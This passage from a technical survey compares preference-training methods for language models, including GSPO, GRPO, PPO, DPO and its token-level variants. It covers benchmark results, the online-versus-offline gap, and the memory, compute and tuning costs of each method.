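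GSPO also has only one sample of each response, and the exact correction for a response is the full probability ratio without the exponent. Taking the geometric mean prevents large fluctuations in the ratio, but the result is no longer the exact correction. The theoretical argument for GSPO is therefore weaker than it first appears, and the case for using it depends mostly on how it performs.

GSPO's reported advantage is greatest for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. In a 48-layer Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, each update changed about 10% of the experts chosen for the same response. Token ratios then fluctuate even if the likelihood of the whole response barely changes. GSPO trained stably without Routing Replay, but GRPO needed it to converge normally. Routing Replay stores and reuses the old policy's choice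 of experts, which requires extra memory and communication.

With the same computation and number of prompts, GSPO also scored higher than GRPO with Routing Replay on competition mathematics and programming, even though it clipped about a hundred times as large a share of tokens. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that GRPO's token-level signal is mostly noise. The Qwen team tuned GRPO's clipping range for this comparison and later used GSPO for its Qwen3 models. Still, the published curves come from one base model and from the team that invented the method.

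Later work has not settled on one level for these ratios. Lambert likewise notes that one extreme token ratio can dominate an update, or clipping can remove scattered tokens and leave a fragmented signal. *ESPO* (2025), however, objects that GSPO's narrow limits discard many samples and slow learning. *HISPO* (2026) works with segments because it objects to GSPO treating a long chain of reasoning as a single unit. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) combines token and sequence ratios. According to *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026), several successors to GRPO, including DAPO and two methods from 2026, keep the token ratio.

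A method can limit updates at the response level and still use rewards for single tokens or steps. Zheng and colleagues also define GSPO-token, which clips by the response's ratio but lets each token have its own advantage. If all tokens in a response have the same advantage, GSPO-token is identical to GSPO. Letting the advantages differ allows it to use step or token rewards, an option they suggest for conversations with several turns.

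## Do methods without a reward model match those with one?

Comparisons of PPO with DPO usually change several things at once. Besides using a reward model, PPO trains on newly generated responses instead of stored ones, can use prompts without preference labels, and has more settings to tune. Any of these differences could explain a win for PPO, so the most informative studies hold some of them fixed.

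### PPO and DPO with the same labels

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* trained Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, on five preference datasets with up to 60,908 pairs each. For every dataset, DPO and PPO's reward model learned from the same pairs, and PPO then wrote new responses to the same prompts. The table gives PPO's score minus DPO's, in points. The average also includes factual knowledge, where the two never differed by more than 0.7:

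| Training data | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | −1.1 | +1.2 |
| HH | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.6 | +1.2 |
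| Mean | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.1 | +0.7 |

PPO's overall lead of 0.7 points is statistically significant but small, and coding is the only category in which it led on every dataset. Its safety lead comes from a single dataset, Chatbot Arena conversations, where training lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, DPO led on safety by an average of 0.2 points. DPO also scored higher on truthfulness on four of the five datasets.

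The result for chat quality depends on the test. Instruction following as a whole barely changed, but PPO led by an average of 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, which is part of that category. PPO-trained models also wrote out their steps on mathematics problems far more often, even without examples that showed them how, which may explain their lead in reasoning.

The choice of data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Training the same model with DPO on 14 datasets produced average scores ranging from 51.5 to 61.0. UltraFeedback gives each response an overall score and separate scores for particular qualities. Ranking the responses by the average of the separate scores raised the model's score from 60.3 to 61.0, as much as PPO gained over DPO.

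PPO also scored higher than DPO in a smaller test on Llama 3 8B. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports 64.9 for PPO with a reward model of the same size and 64.1 for DPO in its table, although its text describes DPO as the better method there.

When Xu, Fu and colleagues wrote *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), products such as ChatGPT used PPO, while DPO-trained models did well on academic benchmarks. They set out to explain this discrepancy. On HH dialogues with Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 rated PPO's answers better than the dataset's chosen ones 57% of the time, compared with 55% for DPO's. In direct comparisons, PPO won 42% and DPO won 30%, and the rest were ties.

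They also tried an iterative version of DPO, in which the policy writes new responses and a reward model labels them. PPO won 36% of comparisons with it and lost 28%. PPO therefore had a modest advantage for chat in both studies.

### Larger gaps in safety and code

The differences were much larger on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues preferred the more helpful response if both were safe and the safer one otherwise. They started from Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and in some runs fine-tuned it further on SafeRLHF's safe responses. Evaluation models that played no part in training scored the results, with helpfulness measured relative to a model released with the dataset:

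| Method | Extra fine-tuning on safe responses | Helpfulness | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | No | −2.62 | 41.6% |
| DPO | No | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| PPO | No | +1.69 | 99.5% |
| DPO | Yes | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| DPO, without pairs of two unsafe responses | Yes | +2.46 | 80.8% |
| DPO, also without pairs of two safe responses | Yes | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | Yes | −2.96 | 99.9% |
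| PPO | Yes | +4.47 | 99.6% |

Much of DPO's weakness here comes from the data. Fine-tuning on safe responses brought the starting model closer to the preference data and raised DPO's safety rate by 16 points. Removing pairs of two unsafe responses, where the preferred one is only less bad than the other, improved both safety and helpfulness. But no version of DPO matched PPO on both measures from the same starting model. Iterative DPO reached PPO's safety rate but stayed unhelpful, even though it used a reward model and new responses.

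Xu and colleagues' widest gap was in competitive programming, but that result doesn't concern learned reward models. Test cases decided whether a program was correct, both for PPO's reward and for the labels in iterative DPO. The table shows the share of introductory problems in the APPS benchmark that Code Llama solved with five attempts:

| Model size | Fine-tuning only | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
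| 7 billion | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13 billion | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34 billion | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

On CodeContests, a harder benchmark, the 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of problems after fine-tuning, 22.4% after PPO, and 3.2% after iterative DPO. After ordinary DPO, it solved none and wrote meaningless fragments of code.

PPO's lead on code depended heavily on tuning. With the largest model, a basic version with a batch size of 64 solved only 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, 16 points below iterative DPO. Normalising the advantages raised this to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy to 44.4%.

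On HH dialogues, the same three changes raised the evaluation reward only from 0.706 to 0.718, so careful tuning mattered far less for chat. The study's main text reports DPO results with different data and starting models but not with different training settings, so it is unclear how much tuning would have helped DPO on code.

### How much of the gap comes from online training?

Using the same direct loss offline and online removes PPO from the comparison. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) did this with the IPO loss in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used four datasets (two for chat, one for summarisation and one for harmlessness). An 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled every pair in place of human judges. They trained the offline policy on these pairs. For the online policy, they trained a second preference model on the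 same pairs and used it to judge the policy's new responses. This second model and the policies each had 770 million parameters.

Online training gave higher win rates than offline training at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. The gap was widest for summaries and helpfulness, and larger policies didn't remove it. The offline runs had the advantage in tuning, because the team pooled the offline results over several learning rates, values of β and training lengths but used one fixed setting for the online runs.

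Tang and colleagues next saved every labeled response pair from an online run and trained the offline policy on them. Training on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly. Training on them in random order was little better than training on the original dataset, except on Chatbot Arena, where it nearly closed the gap with the online policy. Shuffling the pairs hurt performance only when it was heavy.

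In the shuffled runs, the offline policy trained on the same responses as the online one, labelled by the same preference model. So on three of the four datasets, neither the range of responses nor the use of a learned judge can explain the gap. The runs differ in when the policy sees each comparison. Online training compares responses that the policy is likely to write at that moment, whereas a shuffled dataset may begin with fine distinctions between responses the policy would almost never write.

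Better responses didn't help much either. When both responses in every pair came from a policy that had finished online training, offline training improved the starting model only slightly. Pairs close to what the starting model would write were more useful.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, kept even more of the setup constant. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and used the DPO loss with the same settings throughout. They trained the reward model on the same human comparisons as offline DPO, starting from the same fine-tuned model. For the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries per post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. After the same number of training steps, the online version's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's, whether the team used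 all the comparisons or only a fraction of them.

This "online" training uses a single round with a fixed set of samples, so a large gain doesn't require constant resampling. A second round, starting from the offline DPO policy, improved that policy further without new human labels.

The original comparisons came from a variety of models. When Swamy and colleagues replaced them with summaries from the starting model, labelled directly by GPT-4o, offline DPO did about as well as the first online round, closing the first-round gap. An online round after offline DPO still helped, because the policy had changed and the stored pairs no longer matched its outputs.

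Newer work supports the importance of online data. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) found that fully online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well, and both did much better than offline DPO, on tasks with and without checkable answers. "Semi-online" DPO, which updates the response-writing model less often, came close to both. These results also suggest that iterative DPO did poorly on code in the study by Xu and colleagues because of that study's particular set-up. For example, when the model found no correct program, the chosen response was a solution from the dataset that the policy might almost never have written.

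*WildReward* (2026) reports that online DPO improved Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in mathematics, instruction following and writing. It suggests that static data fail because the policy moves away from them.

These results support the DPO loss more than they support training without a reward model. In the experiments by Tang, Swamy and their colleagues, and in *WildReward*, a learned preference or reward model labelled the new responses. DPO trained on new responses still needs a separate preference or reward model unless people, an AI judge or a checking program supply the labels.

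### Is a good answer easier to recognise than to write?

The reward model's usefulness is puzzling, because it learns from the same comparisons that DPO could use directly. Passing data through a model can't add information about what people prefer, and neither can sampling from the policy. Swamy and colleagues prove that if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards, and training finds the exact optimum, both routes lead to the same policy even with limited data. (With a reference model, the proof also assumes that the policy can represent the best solution.)

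They then test several explanations for the gap. Weaker control over the distance from the reference model can't fully explain it, because they used the same regularisation online and offline. If extra samples made optimisation easier, adding more should have raised the win rate, but nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed it.

Reward models predicted held-out preferences better than policies used as scorers, and they were also better at choosing among new summaries. This advantage still needs explaining, because the reward models and policies started from the same model and learned from the same data.

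They favour an explanation based on a generation-verification gap, meaning that judging an answer takes a simpler function than writing one. In their maze example, a judge only has to learn that a path which reaches the exit without crossing a wall is better than any other path, whereas a policy has to learn which way to turn at every junction and needs comparisons that settle each of those choices.

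If training favours simple reward models, the two-stage method searches fewer policies than offline DPO. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate policies, only ten of which are optimal for some simple reward. Offline DPO chooses among all 1,000. The two-stage method first finds a simple reward that fits the comparisons and then computes the best policy for it, so it can only choose one of the ten. If the true reward is simple, this restriction removes mostly bad candidates.

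DPO still faces this difficulty, even though a policy and a reward mathematically determine each other. Computing the policy from the reward requires reinforcement learning. A policy's token scores already contain the result of that computation, and DPO has to learn those scores directly from the comparisons.

Swamy and colleagues tested the idea in three ways:

1. **Small judges.** If summaries are easy to judge, a small reward model should be enough. Reward models much smaller than the policy chose among its samples about as well as reward models of the same size, and larger ones did no better.
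2. **Two-word summaries.** With so little to write, generating should be hardly harder than judging. The gain from an online round shrank to about one percentage point at most.
3. **A complicated reward.** ROUGE-L measures how far a summary repeats the words of a human-written one in the same order. A judge would need to know that summary, and could then simply copy it. An online round brought no gain.

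All three results agree with the hypothesis, but the last two also fit other explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries, so stored pairs cover them better and a policy can drift less. ROUGE-L is hard for a reward model to learn, so any theory in which online training depends on an accurate scorer predicts the same failure.

The experiment with summaries from the starting model also casts doubt on the hypothesis. If narrowing the search were the main benefit, one might expect the reward model to help there too, yet the first online round only matched offline DPO. The steady gap of 10 to 12 points at every dataset size is weak support as well, because the hypothesis predicts that the gap vanishes with enough data but not how much data that takes.

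In Razin and colleagues' test with round trips through a network, the policy classified answers as correct or incorrect almost perfectly but could not generate correct ones, which limits the argument in another way.

How easy answers are to judge also varies between tasks. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, a 70-billion-parameter reward model judged answers better than a 13-billion-parameter one. Picking the best of 16 answers raised the average score by 10.3 points with the larger model and 5.8 with the smaller. The finding that small judges are enough therefore applies to Reddit summaries and may not hold for mathematics or code.

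### When the policy or the reward model is too weak

Shi and colleagues attribute the gap between classical training and DPO to limits on what the policy and reward model can represent. In their analysis of unlimited data, classical training does at least as well as DPO when only the policy is too limited, and DPO does at least as well as classical training when only the reward model is too limited. They also examine whether online DPO changes this result, assuming it receives correct preference labels for its new responses. This gives it better information than online DPO with a learned reward model.

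Online DPO can still do worse than classical training when the policy is too limited but the reward model is not. Shi and colleagues construct a case where it does no better than offline DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring its objective closer to that of RLHF. As in the earlier three-response example, fitting the preferences doesn't lead to the best policy the network can represent.

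If the policy and the reward model are both too limited, and in exactly the same way, classical training with a reward model and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both. A limited reward model inevitably makes errors, and ordinary reward learning spreads them without regard to what the policy currently writes. Online DPO concentrates its comparisons on the policy's current responses, where errors do the most harm.

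In a small test with GPT-2-large, online DPO and RLHF both had access to the true reward, so neither was affected by an inaccurate reward model. Multiplying the reward by a larger factor still increased RLHF's advantage. This is expected in theory, because online DPO's objective approximates RLHF's well only when reward differences are small or the policy already fits them closely.

Shi and colleagues also expect the policy to limit performance more often than the reward model does, because the policy's target is more complicated than the reward. As evidence that rewards can be simple, they cite a study by Yao and colleagues in which an effective reward model used only about 4% to 8% of the available features.

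They then reinterpret the earlier head-to-head results. The results by Xu and colleagues, on their reading, show RLHF winning with a perfect reward signal. This is a fair description of the programming tests but not of SafeRLHF, where PPO's reward model was itself learned. They also count *Unpacking DPO and PPO* as a case of a good reward model beating DPO. That study did find that PPO won, but the quality of the reward model explains little of the result:

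| Reward model for PPO | RewardBench | Gain from picking the best of 16 answers | GSM8K after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13 billion, mixed data | 79.8 | +7.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70 billion, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70 billion, mixed data | 73.9 | +9.5 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

The reward model that ranked answers best on RewardBench produced the worst policy on average, 0.6 points below the policy trained with the reward model that ranked them worst. Only the 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback improved the average, mostly through a five-point gain in mathematics. DPO scored 61.0 when trained on the same UltraFeedback pairs. PPO scored higher with every reward model, so online training may have mattered more than the reward model's accuracy.

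### Mixed results on newer models

Several comparisons from 2025 and 2026 use newer models but are less closely matched than the studies on Pythia and Llama 2. DPO performs better in some of them.

For chat, *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compared trained Qwen and Gemma models with the original instruction-tuned versions on HH dialogues. The table gives win rates without ties:

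| Training | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| DPO, no prior fine-tuning | 46.9% | 47.1% |
| "Direct reward", no prior fine-tuning | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| DPO after fine-tuning | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| "Direct reward" after fine-tuning | 73.8% | 75.9% |

After fine-tuning, DPO scores 8 points higher than the reward-based objective on Qwen but nearly 22 points lower on Gemma. Most of DPO's success on Qwen comes from the fine-tuning. DPO adds only three points to the fine-tuned model's score, while the reward-based objective lowers it. The two methods were never compared directly, and according to the paper, the figures should not be read as a ranking.

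DPO did best in a test of grounding, which means answering from a supplied text even if it contradicts what the model has learned. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) tested models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Five versions of GRPO raised the grounding score by only 0.004 to 0.036, while DPO brought the largest gains and came close to a perfect score on one benchmark. But that benchmark had the same kind of questions as DPO's training pairs. GRPO's basic reward measured overlap with the correct answer, so the test doesn't show how a reward model trained on the same pairs would have done.

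*Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to write plans for another system to carry out. DPO had a success rate of 21% and left 166 instructions unsolved, while GRPO had a success rate of 18% and left 175 unsolved. The difference is small. The paper suggests that DPO did better because it only needs to rank plans for the same instruction, while the size of the reward varies between instructions. This explanation is incomplete, because GRPO also compares responses to the same prompt and rescales their rewards.

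One result on reasoning points the other way. *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems. It measured accuracy and faithfulness, which is whether the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* cites it as finding that GRPO was more faithful than DPO at 14 billion parameters. The comparison is only rough, because the study used about 1,200 preference pairs, 200 test questions and the same settings for every model size.

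Results in one of these areas do not reliably predict results in another. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* found that training only on tasks with checkable answers brought limited gains on other tasks and sometimes made the model worse at them. The same happened when the model was trained only on those other tasks and tested on ones with checkable answers. Training on a mixture improved performance on both.

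### Problems that a reward model brings

PPO's reward model can fail in ways that offline DPO avoids, for example when it has to score answers to unfamiliar prompts. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, the 70-billion-parameter reward models handled such prompts well in school mathematics. PPO training on prompts from GSM8K's training set raised accuracy on that benchmark from 46% to 62% without new preference labels. But with the 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback, training on prompts from outside UltraFeedback gave worse results than training on UltraFeedback's own prompts.

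On Llama 3 8B, PPO with a 70-billion-parameter reward model averaged 65.8, ahead of DPO's 64.1. With mathematics and coding prompts added, PPO's average fell to 58.9, below the model's 61.3 before any preference training. Its reasoning score dropped from 60.8 to 40.6, although the extra prompts were meant to improve these skills. The runs used fixed settings, so better tuning might have prevented the decline.

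The scorer also becomes less reliable as training proceeds. Tang and colleagues found that their learned preference model agreed less often with the larger model that stood in for human judges as the online policy moved away from the original data. Online win rates peaked higher than offline ones, but both eventually fell, so online training still had to be stopped in time.

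## What does each kind of method cost, and how easily can it be adapted?

A reward model takes computation to train and memory to hold, and classical RLHF also requires the policy to keep generating text for the reward model to score. Direct methods avoid most of this, but some token-level refinements require extra resources.

### Models in memory

Most of the memory goes to the models in training. With the common Adam optimiser and mixed precision, each trained parameter takes about 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy and two running averages. A frozen parameter takes only 2. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 128 GB in training and 16 GB when frozen. If every model has this size, the totals are:

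| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Memory for the models | New text during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value model | Reward model, reference model | 288 GB | Yes |
| GRPO with a reward model | Policy | Reward model, reference model | 160 GB | Yes, several responses per prompt |
| DPO | Policy | Reference model | 144 GB | No |
| SimPO, ORPO | Policy | None | 128 GB | No |
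| TDPO | Policy | Reference model | 144 GB, plus full next-token distributions | No |
| TGDPO | Policy, after a separate DPO run | Reference model, DPO-trained model | 160 GB | No |

These figures leave out intermediate results and the software that generates text. All seven methods can learn from the same preference pairs, but PPO and GRPO first use them to train a reward model. The reward model can also be larger than the policy. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* used reward models with 70 billion parameters, which each take 140 GB even when frozen.

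By this count, dropping the reference model saves 11% of DPO's memory. *SimPO* measured a saving of about 10% and a 20% shorter run time on eight H100 GPUs. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025) lists peaks of 77 GB per GPU for DPO and 69 GB for SimPO, but it builds on SimPO's set-up and largely reuses its published results, so these may not be separate measurements.

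DPO can get the same memory saving without changing its loss. The reference model never changes, so a developer can compute its log-probabilities once, store them and remove the model before training starts. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, describes training a 70-billion-parameter model with DPO this way. The team also processed chosen and rejected responses separately to reduce peak memory further, and the training losses stayed nearly identical. Lambert puts the saving from stored log-probabilities at half of peak memory. That is realistic when model weights take up nearly all the memory, but a saving of a tenth is more realistic when the optimiser's 12 bytes per parameter are included.

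### Computation and text generation

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that training takes six operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, which computes the model's output, takes two, and the backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes four. DPO adds a forward pass through the reference model, for a total of eight. Without this extra pass, SimPO would take six, a saving of 25%, which is close to the measured 20%.

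By the same arithmetic, PPO takes about 18 operations per parameter per token if it uses each response for one update: two to generate the response, two each to run the reward and reference models, and six each to train the policy and the value model. This excludes training the reward model, which takes about as much computation as a complete SimPO run if the models are the same size and each trains for one pass over the same pairs.

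These counts understate the difference in running time. Training can process all the tokens of a stored response in parallel, whereas writing a response of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 steps in sequence. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the effect for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Its Instruct models answer directly, and its Think models reason at length first. All of them went through DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The table gives GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour) for the final runs:

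| Model | DPO | Reinforcement learning: updating the policy | Reinforcement learning: writing responses | Reinforcement learning compared with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct | 225 | 472 | 3,305 | 17 times |
| 7B Think | 286 | 4,880 | 4,880 | 34 times |
| 32B Instruct | 775 | 2,853 | 2,853 | 7 times |
| 32B Think | 661 | 27,400 | 68,500 | 145 times |

The Think models' responses averaged over 10,000 tokens. Generating them took about eight times as long as the corresponding update, and the GPUs that ran the updates were idle about three-quarters of the time.

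The reinforcement learning stage started from the DPO model, had different goals and ran for as long as the team found useful, so this is not a comparison of PPO and DPO on the same task. The stage also added 8 to 13 points in instruction following and 5 to 6 in complex reasoning, gains that DPO had not produced. A PPO run for short chat answers would generate far less text.

DPO's figures also leave out the compute that other models used to write the responses before training began. Ai2 used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on a separate supercomputer to generate data for fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, but Morrison and colleagues don't break this total down by stage.

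Removing the frozen reference model shortens offline training noticeably but saves very little time in online training with long responses. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) tested a method in which a model writes text and then learns from the probabilities another model assigns to it. With responses of 16,384 tokens, adding a reference model lengthened each training step by 48 seconds, or 4.4%.

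### The cost of finding good settings

A single DPO run takes little compute, but developers usually run it more than once. For Olmo 3, the final DPO runs took 1,947 GPU-hours and the experiments before them took 65,322, or 97% of the total. Reinforcement learning took 1.4 million GPU-hours in all, 21 times the total for DPO, and 91% to 93% of those hours went to experiments.

Good settings don't always carry over to a new model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that Ai2's OLMo 2 models needed significantly higher learning rates than the Tülu 3 recipe had used for Llama 3.1. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the team tried five DPO learning rates from 0.8 to 2.5 millionths, and 2 millionths worked best. A search like this is manageable. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), which covers the next generation, testing a full set of DPO learning rates took about 18 hours with 64 GPUs per run, although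 cluster faults stretched the work over several days.

DPO has two main settings, β and the learning rate. SimPO adds the margin γ, and TDPO2 adds the weight α. ORPO has λ and doesn't need a separate round of fine-tuning, though it works better with one. PPO requires settings for the reward model, the value model, sampling, clipping and the KL penalty. Its results on programming problems depended heavily on settings like these, so limited tuning is riskier with PPO.

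### The hidden cost of comparing full distributions

TDPO doesn't generate text or train a second model, and Zeng and colleagues describe it as keeping the simplicity of DPO. But its KL terms compare the policy with the reference model over the whole vocabulary at every position. For a response of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000 entries, the amount of reference data differs enormously:

| Loss | What it needs from the reference model | Values per response | Size at two bytes per value |
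|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Log-probability of the response | 1 | 2 bytes |
| Token-weighted DPO | Log-probability of each token in the response | 1,000 | 2 KB |
| TDPO | Probability of every vocabulary entry at each position | 128 million | 256 MB |

Storing TDPO's reference values in advance is impractical. The Llama 3 Instruct data that Huang and colleagues used contain 59,876 pairs, with an average of 357 tokens in the chosen responses and 366 in the rejected ones. DPO's reference values for all of them would fit in about 240 KB. TDPO's would take about 11 TB, so in practice the reference model has to stay in memory and process the data again in every pass.

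During training, DPO's reference model also computes scores for the whole vocabulary, but the program can keep only the one it needs for each token. The published TDPO code holds at least five full-size arrays at once: the raw scores of both models, the log-probabilities of both, and the reference model's probabilities. For a pair of 1,000-token responses, five such arrays take about 2.6 GB at two bytes per value and twice that at four. Zeng and colleagues report neither run time nor memory use. Their models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia 2.8B, have vocabularies of about 50,000 entries, so each array would be less than half as large.

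Computing the KL terms for a few positions at a time lowers peak memory use but doesn't make storage practical. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) has a similar memory problem because it compares a model with a better-informed version of itself. It keeps only the most probable tokens at each position, for example 100, and reports that this avoids virtually all the extra memory while capturing most of the information.

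The same shortcut should work for TDPO, because forward KL gives little weight to tokens with low probability under the reference model. Storing each probability in two bytes and each token ID in four would shrink the 11 TB to about 26 GB. The approximation would be worse at open-ended positions, where the reference model may spread much of its probability over thousands of tokens. TBPO-A avoids the problem by estimating each KL term from a single token, but its estimates are noisier.

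### The price of token weights

The overhead of token weights depends on where they come from. ADPO counts words once and adds almost no computation afterwards. Se-DPO trains a small network to adjust the weights and takes the other inputs from DPO's normal calculations. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, Zhao and colleagues measured 103.7 minutes for Se-DPO, about 7% more than the 97.1 minutes for DPO. *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (2025) reports that another reweighting method is similarly light, with an extra module that takes up 62.5 MB.

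AttentionPO needs two extra forward passes over each pair. By the count of operations above, this increases the computation for one pass of DPO over the data by about half, though a developer can save the resulting weights and reuse them in later passes. TI-DPO computes an additional gradient for every response, and *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a training time about twice that of DPO.

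Methods with an auxiliary model require at least one more training run. For TGDPO, this is a full DPO run on the same data, which roughly doubles the total amount of training even before tuning. The auxiliary model doesn't have to stay in memory, because its scores for the stored responses never change. *TIS-DPO* (2024) likewise treats its token weights as fixed values computed beforehand. If the scores and reference log-probabilities are stored, a TGDPO run needs little more memory than a SimPO run. PPO can't compute its reward model's scores beforehand, because it generates the responses during training.

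### What can change after training?

A separate reward model keeps what the judges preferred apart from the policy that acts on it, so a developer can change one and keep the other. Direct methods store both in the same network, but many uses of a reward model still have an equivalent:

| Task | With a separate reward model | With a direct method |
|---|---|---|
| Train on new prompts without new labels | Score the policy's new responses | Label new pairs with the implicit reward and train again |
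| Pick the best of several answers | One pass through the reward model per answer | One pass each through the policy and the reference model per answer |
| Change the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness | Reweight two reward models and repeat reinforcement learning | Retrain on new labels, or mix two trained policies |
| Change the strength of the KL penalty | Repeat reinforcement learning | Retrain, or mix the policy with the reference model |
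| Learn from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Train the reward model to classify single responses | Use KTO |
| Check what the model has learned | Test the reward model before training the policy | Test the implicit reward after training |

Implicit and explicit rewards are only weakly equivalent on new prompts. An implicit reward can score any text, but Razin and colleagues found it less reliable than an explicit one when the wording changed. Explicit reward models also have limits, since some PPO runs got worse when their prompts came from outside the reward model's training data. A developer can reuse the preference pairs to train a different language model with DPO, but the pairs become less useful as that model's answers diverge from them.

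The easiest way to reuse a reward model is to choose among finished answers with it, because this requires no further training of the policy. This brought clear gains in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. With SimPO, a developer could instead rank answers by their average log-probability, which generation already provides, but these scores come from the policy itself and so share its mistakes.

**Changing the KL penalty.** Lambert points out that β fixes DPO's trade-off between reward and KL divergence during training. The formula for the best policy does offer an adjustment afterwards. A policy trained with β can approximate one trained with a different value, β′:

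$$\pi_{\beta'}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\beta}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta/\beta'}$$

Doubling β halves the exponent, which moves the policy closer to the reference model. The formula is exact for whole responses if $\pi_\beta$ is the best policy for β. But a model generates one token at a time, and applying the formula separately at each token introduces an error.

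In the French greeting example, the best policy writes "Bonjour" 71% of the time with β = 1 and 48% with β = 2. Mixing the two models token by token to approximate β = 2 gives 49%. The error arises at "Bon", because its probability still reflects how the old policy would have continued. Such errors can build up more in longer responses. Mixing also requires running two models for every token, so another DPO run may be cheaper for a product with many users.

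**Changing the balance of goals.** Suppose a developer has one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. To raise the weight on helpfulness from 0.5 to 0.75, the developer can change one number in the reward and rerun reinforcement learning without collecting new labels.

With DPO, the nearest equivalent is to train one policy for each goal, using the same reference model and β. If the combined reward gives weight $w$ to helpfulness and $1-w$ to harmlessness, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{help}}^{\,w}\,\pi_{\text{harm}}^{\,1-w}$. For a borderline request, the helpful policy might give a detailed answer 90% of the time and the harmless policy 20% of the time, with both refusing otherwise. The combined policy would then give a detailed answer 60% of the time with equal weights, and 79% of the time with a weight of 0.75 on helpfulness. Mixing the policies at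 each token is again only approximate. Both routes also require separate labels for the two goals, since a single overall preference doesn't show how the judge balanced them.

**Feedback on single answers.** DPO, SimPO and TDPO learn from pairs of answers, so they can't use a thumbs-up on a single answer. KTO can, and so can a reward model if it is trained to predict ratings instead of the winner of a pair. A developer with both pairs and single ratings could therefore train one reward model on all of the data, whereas DPO's loss is designed for pairs and KTO's for single ratings.

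**Inspecting the result.** With a reward model, a developer can look for faults before any policy learns from them. For example, they can score pairs of answers that differ only in length, and consider changing the data if the longer ones score much higher. The same test works on DPO's implicit reward, but only after the policy has learned the fault. If a PPO-trained policy behaves badly, the developer can also check whether the reward model scored the bad answers highly or whether the optimisation failed. These causes are harder to separate with DPO. Good test results don't guarantee a good policy. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, the reward model with the best RewardBench score produced the worst policy. A token-level method gives more numbers to inspect, but they depend on the reference model and don't directly show what the judges valued.

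### What developers report using

Ai2's published recipes for Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 all use supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on preference data, then reinforcement learning with rewards from programs that check answers. None of them uses a token-level direct loss in place of DPO.

Ai2 also tried PPO, a classical preference-training method. *Tulu 3* reports that its average scores were slightly lower than DPO's across several settings for the KL penalty and the learning-rate schedule.

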